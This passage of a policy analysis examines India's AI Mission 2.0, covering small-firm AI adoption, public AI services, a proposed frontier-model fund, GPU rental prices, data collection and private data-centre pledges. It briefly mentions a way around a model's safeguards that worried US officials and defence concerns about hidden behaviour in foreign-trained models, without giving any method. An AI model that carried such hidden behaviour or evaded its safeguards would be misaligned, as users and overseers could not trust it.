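Other figures vary widely. ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, puts AI adoption among India's small and medium firms at 15 per cent. In a 2026 study of about 250,000 small firms, Vi Business, which sells telecom services to companies, found that about 25 per cent used AI, according to TelecomTalk. In a 2026 survey by the payments company PayNearby, 71 per cent of small retailers had used AI tools for their business, Asianet Newsable reported.

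These surveys asked different people different questions. PayNearby's respondents were probably more comfortable with digital tools than most shopkeepers, and having used AI is a much lower standard than having built it into daily work. Both companies also sell digital services to small businesses and benefit if adoption looks widespread. The safest reading is that a minority of small firms use AI regularly and many more have tried it.

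The obstacles facing the others give the government's case more support. Firms told the World Bank that the main ones were lack of knowledge and high costs, and ISAS adds a shortage of effective, easy-to-use tools. A free set of tested tools would address all of these directly.

Ready-made tools might not be enough for the weakest firms. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It improved results at businesses that were already doing well, but not at less profitable ones, whose owners struggled to choose and apply its advice. A Czech programme that combined training, peer learning and exposure to different tools raised AI adoption by 26 per cent. So AI Mission 2.0 would probably need to pay people to teach small firms how to use the tools, but Vaishnaw's outline of the bouquet doesn't mention any trainers.

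A government tool for general office work would also have to beat products that small-business owners already know. Small firms can already use ChatGPT or Gemini, often for free, and India was among the five countries with the most ChatGPT traffic as early as March 2024. The government has a better chance with jobs that large foreign companies have less reason to do well, such as explaining a state subsidy in Odia.

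### Do people use public AI tools?

The best Indian evidence comes from farming. Krushi Samruddhi, an advice service for farmers in Odisha, grew from about three million users in 2022 to more than seven million. A 2025 evaluation found better farming practices, larger harvests and fewer severe losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. But the service started in 2018 and added AI later, so the evaluation can't show how much of the gain came from AI. In Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each.

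These services support the claim that ordinary people can benefit from AI without a frontier model. They grew out of particular government programmes, without a common platform. Kisan e-Mitra's 2.7 million queries show demand, but not whether the answers were right or solved anyone's problem.

The health results need similar caution. Wadhwani AI, the non-profit that developed the screening tool Cough Against TB with the government's tuberculosis programme, says the tool correctly flags nine in ten people who need a further test. A health department would also want to know how many healthy people it flags, because each of them takes up a test. A more useful government assessment in Maharashtra compared software with radiologists at reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and found the software cheaper and more accurate.

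Bhashini is the closest thing India has to the shared layer that Vaishnaw describes, since many public services can use the same translation system. In September 2026 the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, adopted a version of it to translate audit documents (Prokerala's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026)). Bhashini had to customise the tool to keep the auditor's terminology consistent and meet its security requirements, and people still oversee the translations. Each serious user may need a good deal of separate work, even when the underlying system is shared.

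Reaching people who speak smaller languages takes more work. Nag said some languages had no digital data when Bhashini began, so its staff went into the field with pictures and recorded people describing them. Goa's government is now running a similar collection drive for Konkani.

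## The case for a larger public fund for Indian frontier models

Vaishnaw's platform for farmers and small firms could run on foreign AI models. Supporters of a much larger public fund think this would be a mistake, because a foreign company or its government could withdraw a model that Indian services depend on. They also argue that the IndiaAI Mission's grants are too small to pay for an Indian alternative of similar quality.

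Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, called for more investment in Indian models, computing and talent in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026). He has an obvious interest, since Sarvam would probably be among the first recipients. But the article appeared four days after the American government provided the best evidence so far for his position.

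### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, which was 2:51 am the next day in India. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers.

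Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

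Indian customers had no warning and nobody to appeal to, and the models went offline despite their supplier's objections. Indian companies are becoming more exposed to decisions like this. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed to give 50,000 employees access to Claude and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies.

The next order could be worse for India. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in American export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. If AI companies build such checks, they could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers, and Washington would presumably face less pressure to reverse the decision.

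A supplier can also change its terms without any government involved. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study attempts at misuse, and admitted that this had real downsides with customers. An Indian hospital with stricter privacy rules would have to accept the change or find another model.

This is good evidence that access can disappear overnight, but weaker evidence that India needs its own frontier model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the order didn't apply to its competitors. A service that could switch models easily, as Vaishnaw's common structure is meant to allow, would have lost some quality for under three weeks. The case for an Indian frontier model depends on the more serious possibility that the US government restricts several companies at once or keeps restrictions in place for years.

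The Indian government took the episode seriously. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* cites an Economic Times report that the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The government would use the recommendations to widen the IndiaAI Mission or start a separate programme.

### Why small grants don't add up

The first phase set aside ₹1,971 crore for the innovation centre, which funds foundation models. Split equally among the 20 models the government has chosen, that would be about ₹99 crore each, or $10 million at the mid-2026 exchange rate. Sarvam's project was larger, at ₹246.71 crore, or about $26 million. In June 2026 the company raised nine times that amount from private investors, partly to train what it calls its next frontier model.

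Twenty small grants can't replace one large grant, because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together. Each GPU processes part of the data and constantly exchanges results with the others, so they need to be close together with very fast connections. The 38,000 GPUs in common compute are spread among 14 or 15 providers, and no team could use them all as a single machine. Supporters of a larger fund therefore need the government to spend much more and give most of the money to a few companies, both of which are unpopular.

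### From a doubled outlay to a ₹20,000 crore fund

The industry was asking for more money well before the American order. *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported in September 2025 that AI infrastructure providers and technology start-ups wanted the government to double the IndiaAI Mission's outlay. The money would subsidise more GPUs and bring more model builders into the programme. Infrastructure providers rent out GPUs, so they would have gained from the extra subsidy regardless of the quality of the models.

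One of the reporters' sources said the government was willing and would "double it but in blocks". A senior official contradicted this, saying that MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. Outlook Business' *Explained* nonetheless called the request "India's ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission" in its headline, although no such mission existed and the figure was roughly twice the approved outlay.

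The Economic Times reported in September 2026 that a ₹20,000 crore National Frontier AI and Compute Fund was under discussion. The 2025 request was for the same amount, but to expand the existing mission, whereas this would be a separate fund for advanced models and the computing they need. The proposal may have come out of NITI Aayog's review.

The government had not announced the fund by 6 December, so it had made no commitment about how many years the money would cover, how much would go to chips, who would choose the recipients, or whether they would receive grants or sell shares to the state. It was also unclear whether the ₹20,000 crore would be all of AI Mission 2.0's budget, part of it, or an addition to it.

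By 29 September, K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired senior civil servant, was already asking for a share of the fund for Punjab, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran. He wanted models for farming, water management and the Punjabi language. These may well be worth funding, but they don't require a frontier model, and every state could make a similar request. If the government divided the fund equally among 20 projects, each would get ₹1,000 crore, or about $105 million, which is less than half of what Sarvam raised in June.

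### How a subsidy can become a shareholding

If the state gives a company a large sum and the company succeeds, taxpayers might reasonably expect some of the profit. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reported that the government's call for proposals allowed the state to take equity from the start, alongside grants and computing credits paid as teams reached agreed milestones.

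Sarvam is the first prominent test. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported in June 2026 that the government expected to own 1 to 2 per cent of the company. The government would pay no cash for the shares because Sarvam had issued it *compulsorily convertible debentures* in return for subsidised GPUs.

A compulsorily convertible debenture is company debt that must turn into shares at an agreed time or event, so the holder receives shares instead of repayment. This suits a young company whose value is hard to judge. Sarvam and the government could agree on the computing support first and leave the share price until private investors had set one.

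Those investors did so in Sarvam's Series B, its second major round of funding. According to Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026), the company had raised $234 million of a $300 million target by 15 June, at a valuation of $1.5 billion including the new money. The Indian IT company HCLTech supplied $150 million. According to PropNewsTime, it paid ₹1,427.25 crore for 10.46 per cent of Sarvam. The other investors were Bessemer Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners. In August the chipmaker Nvidia joined a $75 million extension of the round, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*.

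At a valuation of $1.5 billion, 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam is worth $15 million to $30 million, or about ₹143 crore to ₹285 crore. The reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore would buy only 0.7 per cent at that price. PIB puts the government's total support at about ₹246.7 crore, the full cost of the project, which would buy 1.7 per cent. The reported stake fits the larger figure better, but the state could have paid the smaller one. Early investors often convert to equity at a discount, and a discount of about 30 per cent would turn ₹98.68 crore into a 1 per cent stake.

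A holding this small gives the government a share of any profit but little say in the company. A ₹20,000 crore fund could give it more say. If the government invested ₹5,000 crore in Sarvam at a pre-money valuation of $1.5 billion, it would own about a quarter of the company, more than twice HCLTech's stake.

Mint reported that when officials first considered exchanging GPU access for equity, start-up founders liked the assurance of having the state as an investor, but other investors worried about conflicts of interest. The government decides who gets cheap chips, and it will write the rules on AI. If it also owned a quarter of one model builder, that company's competitors would have good reason to doubt the government's fairness.

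### What ₹20,000 crore would buy

HCLTech's purchase implies an exchange rate of about ₹95.15 to the dollar in June 2026. At that rate, which the table also uses, ₹20,000 crore (₹200 billion) is about $2.1 billion.

| Sum | ₹ crore | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| First phase's innovation centre, average per chosen model | 99 | 10 |
| Sarvam's project under the first phase | 247 | 26 |
| Sarvam's private funding by 15 June 2026 | 2,227 | 234 |
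| Proposed fund | 20,000 | 2,102 |
| AI infrastructure spending by five American companies in 2026 | 7,136,000 | 750,000 |

The last row is the World Bank's projection of what the five companies would spend in one year, $750 billion. That is about $2.05 billion a day, so the whole fund would equal a little over one day of their spending. The average company among the five would spend about $150 billion in the year, some 70 times the fund.

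This comparison exaggerates India's disadvantage. The five companies are building data centres to serve customers around the world, and training a new model takes only part of that capacity. A fairer comparison would be with a single laboratory's training budget, which is much smaller.

A ₹20,000 crore fund would pay for about 688 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 at this year's tender price of ₹290.70 an hour. That would keep about 78,500 B200s running non-stop for a year, or 15,700 for five years. Sarvam's allocation under the first phase was 4,096 of the older, less powerful H100s.

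The fund is large enough for a serious attempt at an advanced model if the government gives nearly all of it to one or two teams and spends it quickly. But that estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and bidders doubted that the B200 price could last. A year later the leading laboratories would have newer models, and the Indian team would need more money to keep up.

Private investors could add to the fund, as they did for Sarvam, but India has much less private money than the US. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts American AI investment at about 50 times India's. Supporters of the fund can reasonably cite this gap as a reason for the state to step in. The gap also means that the state would be competing against investors who have far more to spend and to lose.

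### Foreign chips and the planned Indian GPU

Sarvam calls itself a sovereign AI company, and its strongest claim to that label is that it trained its models from scratch in India. BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* objects that Sarvam has American venture capital firms among its investors and relies on chips whose supply chains run through several countries. It argues that the more seriously a country pursues sovereign AI, the more it depends on resources it doesn't control. Most of a ₹20,000 crore fund could be spent on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia now owns part of Sarvam.

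This objection is right about the dependence, but chips and hosted models carry different risks. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in India within hours because the model ran on computers under its control. If Washington stopped chip exports, the GPUs already in Indian data centres would still work. India would have a few years to find other suppliers before those GPUs became badly outdated. But it would struggle to expand in the meantime, which a team trying to reach the frontier has to do.

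The government's longer-term answer is an Indian GPU. Krishnan said in an interview on 4 November that it would come under Semicon 2.0 and take about 24 months, which points to November 2028. "We should have a GPU chip of our own," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. The target is ambitious, since Vaishnaw said two days after the interview that the government was still finalising the roadmap.

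India has begun the design work. Researchers at IIT Delhi have designed a working "micro-GPU" that could suit AI tasks and small computers built into other devices, according to Rediff's *IIT Delhi Breakthrough* (2026). IANS's *Govt extends Rs 130 crore support to BigEndian for indigenous AI chip* (2026) reports that a government board agreed in October to provide ₹130 crore to BigEndian Semiconductors, a Bengaluru company developing an AI chip. Indian companies also assemble AI servers, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026), though these servers can still contain imported processors.

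After designing a GPU, India would also need to have it manufactured. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. India's first commercial chip factory, which Tata Electronics is setting up in Gujarat, isn't yet in production, so India would probably have its first GPU made abroad as well. Developers would then need software that runs existing models on the new chip. Vaishnaw has spoken of Indian GPUs mainly for inference, which is easier to support than training. An Indian chip might eventually make it safer to run a model during an export ban, but it's unlikely to train a frontier model this decade.

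### Would downloaded models be enough?

A cheaper way to guard against a repeat of what happened in June is to use open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download. No American order could have deleted a copy from an Indian government server. Adapting such a model can also be cheap. The 5,000 GPU-hours that the IndiaAI portal approves automatically would cost ₹7.65 lakh, or about $8,000, on H100s at the unsubsidised May 2025 price of ₹153 an hour.

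For most of the uses Vaishnaw has in mind, this is a very good answer. A crop-advice tool needs Odia and local farming knowledge more than it needs the reasoning ability of the world's best model. The needs of the armed forces and the people defending India's power grid are a much stronger justification for spending ₹20,000 crore than the needs of farmers.

Supporters of a fund have two good replies. First, developers can stop publishing their models. India would keep the old versions, but these would fall further behind each year, and a ministry defending its networks might face attackers with much better models. Second, a team that only adapts other people's models may never learn to train one from scratch, and India couldn't quickly assemble a team with that skill in an emergency.

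The argument about skills is convincing, but it supports a smaller programme than the one its backers want. Sarvam has already trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) from scratch in India. India would preserve these skills by steadily funding a few teams like this, without trying to match the American laboratories. It could then spend more if foreign developers began closing off their models.

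### Reserving critical work for Indian models

Funding for training is of limited use if nobody buys the resulting models, so the government may buy some from Indian companies itself. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports, citing unnamed officials, that the government is likely to push for Indian models in critical sectors that it owns and runs, such as defence and aerospace. It could also ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely.

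The case for Indian models is strongest in defence. A military unit can't rely on a service that another government can switch off, and it has good reason to worry about hidden behaviour in a model that a foreign company trained. Parts of the defence sector are already developing models for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks, and officials have asked them to look at how they could use models from the IndiaAI Mission.

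The plan could also leave important departments with worse tools. One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models, but didn't explain how anyone had measured this. Even if the figure is right, the missing 20 per cent could include finding security flaws or handling long technical tasks, the jobs a defence ministry would care about most. A complete ban would deliberately impose the kind of loss that the American order caused in June, though with more time to prepare.

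It's also unclear whether a ban would cover a foreign open-weight model running on the government's own computers. Foreigners couldn't cut off access to such a model, so banning it would mainly protect Indian companies from competition. If the state also owned shares in Sarvam, it would be reserving customers for a company it hoped to profit from.

A preference for Indian models that meet a published standard would avoid much of this problem, because departments could keep a downloaded foreign model where no Indian one was good enough. The choice of Indian models will be narrow for some time in any case. Five of the companies chosen to build them (Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI) were still working on releases that officials expected over the following 12 to 15 months.

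## The case for paying for data instead of chips

Most of a ₹20,000 crore fund for frontier models would probably go on chips. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who also writes on AI, argues that India should instead put more of its new spending into collecting text and speech in its own languages. He doesn't want to end the computing subsidy, and accepts that researchers need machines and that a start-up can't begin without GPUs.

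Sahdev applies a standard test for subsidies, which is whether the thing would happen anyway without public money. He thinks computing fails the test and data passes it, for three reasons:

1. Computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India pays for it.
2. GPUs lose their value within a few years, so money spent on them leaves little behind.
3. Nobody will collect much of India's speech and writing unless the government pays, and some of it will soon disappear.

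For the mission's spending, Sahdev relies on Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, who found that the components other than computing seem to get little funding. Reddy's analysis adds that Indian generative models received over 85 per cent of the computing subsidy, which it puts at more than ₹1,100 crore. (That is more than the mission's total spending up to March 2026 on the same analysis's figures, so it presumably includes subsidies that the government had approved but not yet paid.)

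Sahdev calls for moving money into data, but Reddy does not. He suggests that the subsidies also create demand for Indian data centres, and he looks to the government's general research funds for long-term strength.

### Does computing get cheaper by itself?

The best evidence for Sahdev's argument comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

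The cost of a given AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold two years later. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold on another. Even the slowest of these rates would cut a bill by more than two-thirds in a year, so a ministry that wants a chatbot of a fixed quality can save a lot by waiting.

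But these are prices for using a model, and the IndiaAI Mission mostly subsidises GPU rental. The price of an answer can fall while GPU rents rise, because it depends on both the hourly rent and the number of answers the chip produces in an hour. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.69 an hour and produces 1,000 answers in that time, so each costs 0.27 cents. If a more efficient model raises output to 10,000 answers an hour while the rent rises 22 per cent to $3.28, each answer costs 0.03 cents, about an eighth as much as before.

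Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents and the price of AI tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) moved in opposite directions during 2026. Rents rose sharply in the autumn. The figures below come from a Korean report (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), a Chinese one (TMTPost, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*) and a Ukrainian article (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*). Ornn and SemiAnalysis track market rents, and Nebius is a cloud company that publishes its own prices.

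| Chip and price | Period in 2026 | Before, $ per hour | After, $ per hour | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Ornn | August to September | 2.69 | 3.28 | 22% |
| H100, Nebius | From 1 October | 3.85 | 4.50 | 17% |
| B200, Nebius | From 1 October | 7.15 | 8.50 | 19% |
| B200, SemiAnalysis | September to December | 5.52 | 6.62 | 20% |
| B200, Ornn | September to December | 6.38 | 8.92 | 40% |

Nebius also raised one of its charges for memory by about 41 per cent, a steeper rise than for any of its GPUs, in a year when memory chips were scarce. AI servers need a lot of memory, so a shortage makes new servers more expensive and increases the value of those already running.

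A team that put off renting in August 2026 to wait for a lower price would have paid more in December. The rise may not last, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, and Ornn saw a small dip after new American restrictions on Chinese customers. Computing also gets cheaper over the long run. Roodman and Bye say the cost of AI is falling six times faster than the cost of computing, which, if they are comparing compound rates, means computing still gets about a third cheaper each year.

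Indian users have avoided most of this so far. This year's tender price for a B200 is ₹290.70 an hour, about $3.06 at the June exchange rate and less than half of either market figure for December. The subsidy would reduce it further. Indian teams can therefore get chips through the government at prices the world market doesn't offer, which weakens Sahdev's claim that public money only speeds up what would happen anyway.

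Suppliers also have a reason to want foreign customers besides the weak Indian demand that officials have mentioned. If they can get twice as much for the same chip abroad, they may not renew at the Indian price.

Epoch's figure also may not apply to India. Its five benchmarks cover maths, science and games of skill, and none tests whether a model can understand a farmer speaking Santali. The price of a good answer in Santali may therefore not have fallen 13-fold a year. If it has fallen more slowly because models have so little Santali to learn from, that strengthens Sahdev's case for data but weakens his case against chips.

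### Who loses when a GPU gets old?

Sahdev compares chips to stoves and data to ingredients, and says India has "bought a great many stoves". Sahdev also says a GPU is close to scrap after about eight years. But private companies own nearly all the chips in common compute, so they bear most of the loss as the chips age.

His objection still holds in a different form. A GPU-hour can be used only once, so the public money buys only what a team produces with it. That might be a model, which will be out of date in a few years, or engineers who have learned how to train one. A good recording of spoken Bodo, a language of Assam, could help anyone train speech models for the next fifty years.

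The latest GPU round makes his warning more relevant, because the government plans to guarantee purchases for up to five years. The government will be paying far too much by the end of that period if rents fall by a third a year, but it will have made a very good deal if they keep rising.

Recent rental prices don't support the idea that chips become worthless quickly. Nvidia launched the H100 in September 2022, and four years later its rent was rising because customers who couldn't get newer chips were renting old ones. 정 reports that the H100 still cost about half as much to rent as a B200. This doesn't disprove Sahdev's eight-year estimate, since the H100 is only halfway through that period, and rents would presumably drop if the shortage of new chips ended.

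### Will anyone collect the data without public money?

India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages, and Indians speak hundreds more. Sahdev thinks an Indian model could do better than a foreign one in these languages, and that the material for training it is getting scarcer.

One of his reasons is that machines now write much of the web. When a model learns from other models' output, rare words and regional usages tend to disappear first. This is a good reason to be careful with new web pages, but developers can still get older human writing from copies of the web made before chatbots.

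He also points to privacy law, which makes personal data harder to collect. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, for example, sets requirements for anyone who handles such data. But a public programme would have to meet similar consent standards, so the law makes data more expensive for everyone, which is not in itself a reason for the state to pay.

The loss of speakers is a much better argument for paying for data, because nobody can record fluent speech in a language after its last fluent speakers die. Much of what people in India know about local plants, soils and illnesses exists only in speech, and many of those who know it are old.

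This urgency applies mainly to small languages and unwritten knowledge. Hindi, Bengali and Tamil each have at least tens of millions of speakers, and a fieldworker could record them in 2036 as easily as in 2026. The most urgent recordings are therefore often not the ones that would help the most AI users. A language with 5,000 speakers is still worth recording, but a national archive might do it better than an AI programme.

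AIKosh already has 7,541 datasets from 20 sectors, according to PIB, but that total is a poor measure of its language coverage, because a rainfall table and a thousand hours of speech each count as one dataset. Bhashini supports more than 36 languages and offers over 350 AI models, but "support" can mean anything from translating short text to understanding a villager on a bad phone line.

Hours of speech are a better measure. By 2024 AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, had recorded about 7,300 hours across all 22 scheduled languages for its IndicVoices collection. It had transcribed about 1,600 of those hours, with a median of 73 per language. Bhashini helped pay for this with public money, which fits Sahdev's view. But Google has funded Project Vaani, in which the Indian Institute of Science records speech from districts across the country. So companies will pay for some Indian data,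 though they have less reason to pay for languages with few customers.

More data would cost little compared with chips. Moving 5 per cent of the first phase's computing allocation, or about ₹228 crore, to the datasets platform would more than double the platform's budget. If an hour of speech cost ₹10,000 to record, check and transcribe, that sum would pay for about 228,000 hours, or over 10,000 for each scheduled language if divided equally. Even if the true cost were several times higher, the programme would still be far larger than IndicVoices was in 2024.

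Sahdev doesn't show how much these recordings would improve a model, which is the biggest gap in his case. The first few hundred hours of a language probably help far more than the same amount added to a large Hindi collection. The government could check this by training the same speech model on 100, 500 and 2,000 hours of one language and testing each version on new speakers. It would then know when to stop paying for recordings in one language and move to the next.

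Besides fieldwork, he wants the government to scan court and land records, theses and farm-advice notes, and to digitise All India Radio's tapes. These archives already exist, so the state would pay only for scanning, correcting and, in some cases, removing private details. For a tool that advises farmers, years of notes by agricultural officers might be more useful than even a large number of recorded conversations.

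His idea for Bhashini is harder to defend. The service reportedly handled around 2.5 billion requests in 2026, and Sahdev says each one is a sentence submitted by a person, which would make them a valuable record of how Indians talk. But many could be automatic requests from websites or offices translating documents in bulk. Others could contain medical details or complaints about officials, from people who never agreed to help train AI. Sahdev does say the government must first settle who owns this data and what consent it needs. Until it does, keeping the requests could make people afraid to use the service.

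### Why the mission would still need chips

Data is of little use to AI developers without computers to process it. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2025) says India needs good datasets, affordable computing and links to its digital public services. That list doesn't settle how the government should divide the money. Because data and computing are useful only together, the next rupee should go to whichever is in shorter supply, and that differs between teams. A group with 50 hours of Santali speech needs fieldworkers, while a group with a large Hindi collection may need GPUs.

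Some teams can't wait for better data or cheaper chips, since a start-up that loses a year may also lose its engineers and customers. Start-ups and researchers told Business Standard (2026) that cheap GPUs were an important step but were unlikely to close India's gap in AI by themselves. That supports keeping the subsidy but not necessarily expanding it, especially since many of the pool's chips were idle in early 2026.

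The size of India's GPU pool can support either side. BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* compares India's 38,000 GPUs with the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s at Meta, 34 times as many. Someone who wants an Indian frontier model will see a need for many more chips. Sahdev could reply that India will never win that contest and should invest in something Meta doesn't have.

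Developers can also generate data with computers. To train an Odia model, they can machine-translate English encyclopedia articles or have a larger model write new examples. Such synthetic data is already common. It makes up nearly two-thirds of Sangraha, a 251-billion-token dataset that AI4Bharat released in 2024, and much of it was translated from English.

Translated text can teach a model grammar and general facts cheaply. But it can't supply what the English source never contained, such as an Odia farmer's word for a particular pest, and the model will also learn the translator's mistakes. Synthetic speech has the same weakness with accents and dialects. The method works worst for small languages, where people need it most, because a translation system needs human examples before it can produce anything reliable. Synthetic data therefore justifies spending less on ordinary Hindi text,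 but not on fieldwork.

The government could also use the computing subsidy to get more data. The Takshashila Institution proposes vouchers that teams could spend with any private cloud company that meets open technical standards. In return, the teams would have to publish the resulting models and datasets. A start-up that collected 500 hours of Konkani speech to build a product would have to share the recordings with everyone. Some companies would refuse, since their data may be their main advantage over competitors. A fairer rule might let them keep the data private for a year or two, or pay full price for their chips instead of sharing it.

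Neither chips nor recordings will help much without people who can use them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that India's AI programme lacked talent and research as well as data, and that the government had in practice concentrated on computing and, to some extent, on language models. Sahdev's plan needs clerks, lawyers and fieldworkers to make recordings, a different set of workers from those in most AI strategies. Much of the first phase's money was unspent, so a bigger data budget would achieve little until somebody hired these workers.

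## The case for leaving infrastructure to private investors

Companies have pledged far more money for Indian data centres than the government has budgeted for AI. If they keep their promises, the government may not need to spend much on computing, and could put its money into data, training and applications instead.

The figure most often quoted in support of this comes from the January briefing, where Vaishnaw said that about $70 billion of investment was "in the execution phase" since the IndiaAI Mission's launch, as Athrady reported. The mission can't be spending this money itself, because the sum is about 56 times the first phase's entire outlay of about $1.25 billion. Telecom Live's *India attracts $70 billion investment in AI infra* could easily give readers the wrong impression, because it put the sum and AI Mission 2.0 in the same headline.

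### What the $70 billion counts

Most of the private investment appears to consist of promises by three American companies. In December 2025, Free Press Journal's *India emerges as global digital hub for AI data centres* put their total at $67.5 billion.

| Company | Announced | Pledge | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion | Five years | AI hub in Visakhapatnam |
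| Microsoft | 9 December 2025 | $17.5 billion | Four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
| Amazon | 10 December 2025 | $35 billion | To 2030 | All its Indian businesses |

Amazon's pledge is the largest, but much of it has nothing to do with AI infrastructure. Amazon (2025) said the $35 billion was for "all its businesses in India", which include its delivery operation. In April Amazon (2026) counted about $300 million for delivery staff and warehouses towards the total. In June it promised an additional $13 billion for AI and cloud computing, bringing its planned spending there to just over $21 billion for 2026 to 2030. The $35 billion pledged in December therefore presumably included only about $8 billion for AI and cloud computing. On that basis, the three companies had promised about $40 billion for AI infrastructure when Vaishnaw spoke, though he may also have been counting smaller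 projects such as Meta's.

The phrase "execution phase" also overstates the progress. At Davos nine days earlier, Vaishnaw had called the same $70 billion "confirmed", according to News On AIR's *World looks at India as a key driver of global innovation* (2026). Analytics India Magazine's *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026* described it as commitments. Construction can start years after a commitment is made. Google didn't break ground in Visakhapatnam until April, three months after the briefing.

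Very little of the $70 billion can have turned into working data centres yet. Google's $15 billion is for a hub of 1 gigawatt (GW), the usual way of measuring a data centre by the electricity it can draw. At that price, $70 billion would buy about 4.7 GW. All the data centres in India together had about 1.6 GW in November, according to EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026), and most of that existed before these pledges. (This is only a rough check, since a centre without AI chips costs much less per gigawatt.)

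### The $200 billion forecast

On 17 February, the day he outlined AI Mission 2.0, Vaishnaw gave a much bigger number. News reports agree that it was $200 billion but not on what it was for:

- **The whole AI industry.** Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers* reported up to $200 billion over two years for everything from energy and chips to applications. Zee Business' *AI Mission 2.0 in pipeline, $200+ billion AI investment expected* gave it two to three years.
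- **Data centres alone.** ThePrint's *‘India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres’* (2026) reported more than $200 billion over two years.

Both versions include the $70 billion. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026) reported that the Google, Microsoft and Amazon pledges were part of the $200 billion, and that the government only hoped for the rest. Three days later Vaishnaw put infrastructure pledges at over $250 billion, according to domain-b's *The concrete cloud*. But Compute Forecast's *India’s $200 Billion Data Centre Ambition* (2026) reported that in September Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, was still describing $200 billion as potential investment.

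Official totals were already hard to reconcile. exchange4media's *India must build AI infrastructure at home* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw said on 1 February that announcements totalled about $90 billion, including the $70 billion. Two weeks later, the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) listed $70 billion under way and an *additional* $90 billion announced, for a total of $160 billion. It seems more likely that somebody misread the first figure than that companies announced another $70 billion in a fortnight.

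Large totals like this are easy to produce. Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, said in November that his state alone had attracted proposals worth ₹32.49 lakh crore since June 2024 (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). That is about $340 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate. It covers all industries, but it is well above Vaishnaw's forecast for AI in the whole country.

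### How the tax holiday works

The government's main contribution to these projects is a tax exemption. In the February budget, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed that foreign companies pay no Indian income tax until March 2047 on income from cloud services (computing rented over the internet) that they sell from Indian data centres.

Foreign companies had worried that using a data centre in India would give them a "taxable presence" there, as Business Today's *Budget 2026 govt clarifies data centre tax holiday* (2026) explains. India might then have taxed part of what they earned from customers in other countries. The exemption removes this risk, but an Indian company, which can be the foreign company's subsidiary, must own and run the data centre. Sales to customers in India must also go through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual.

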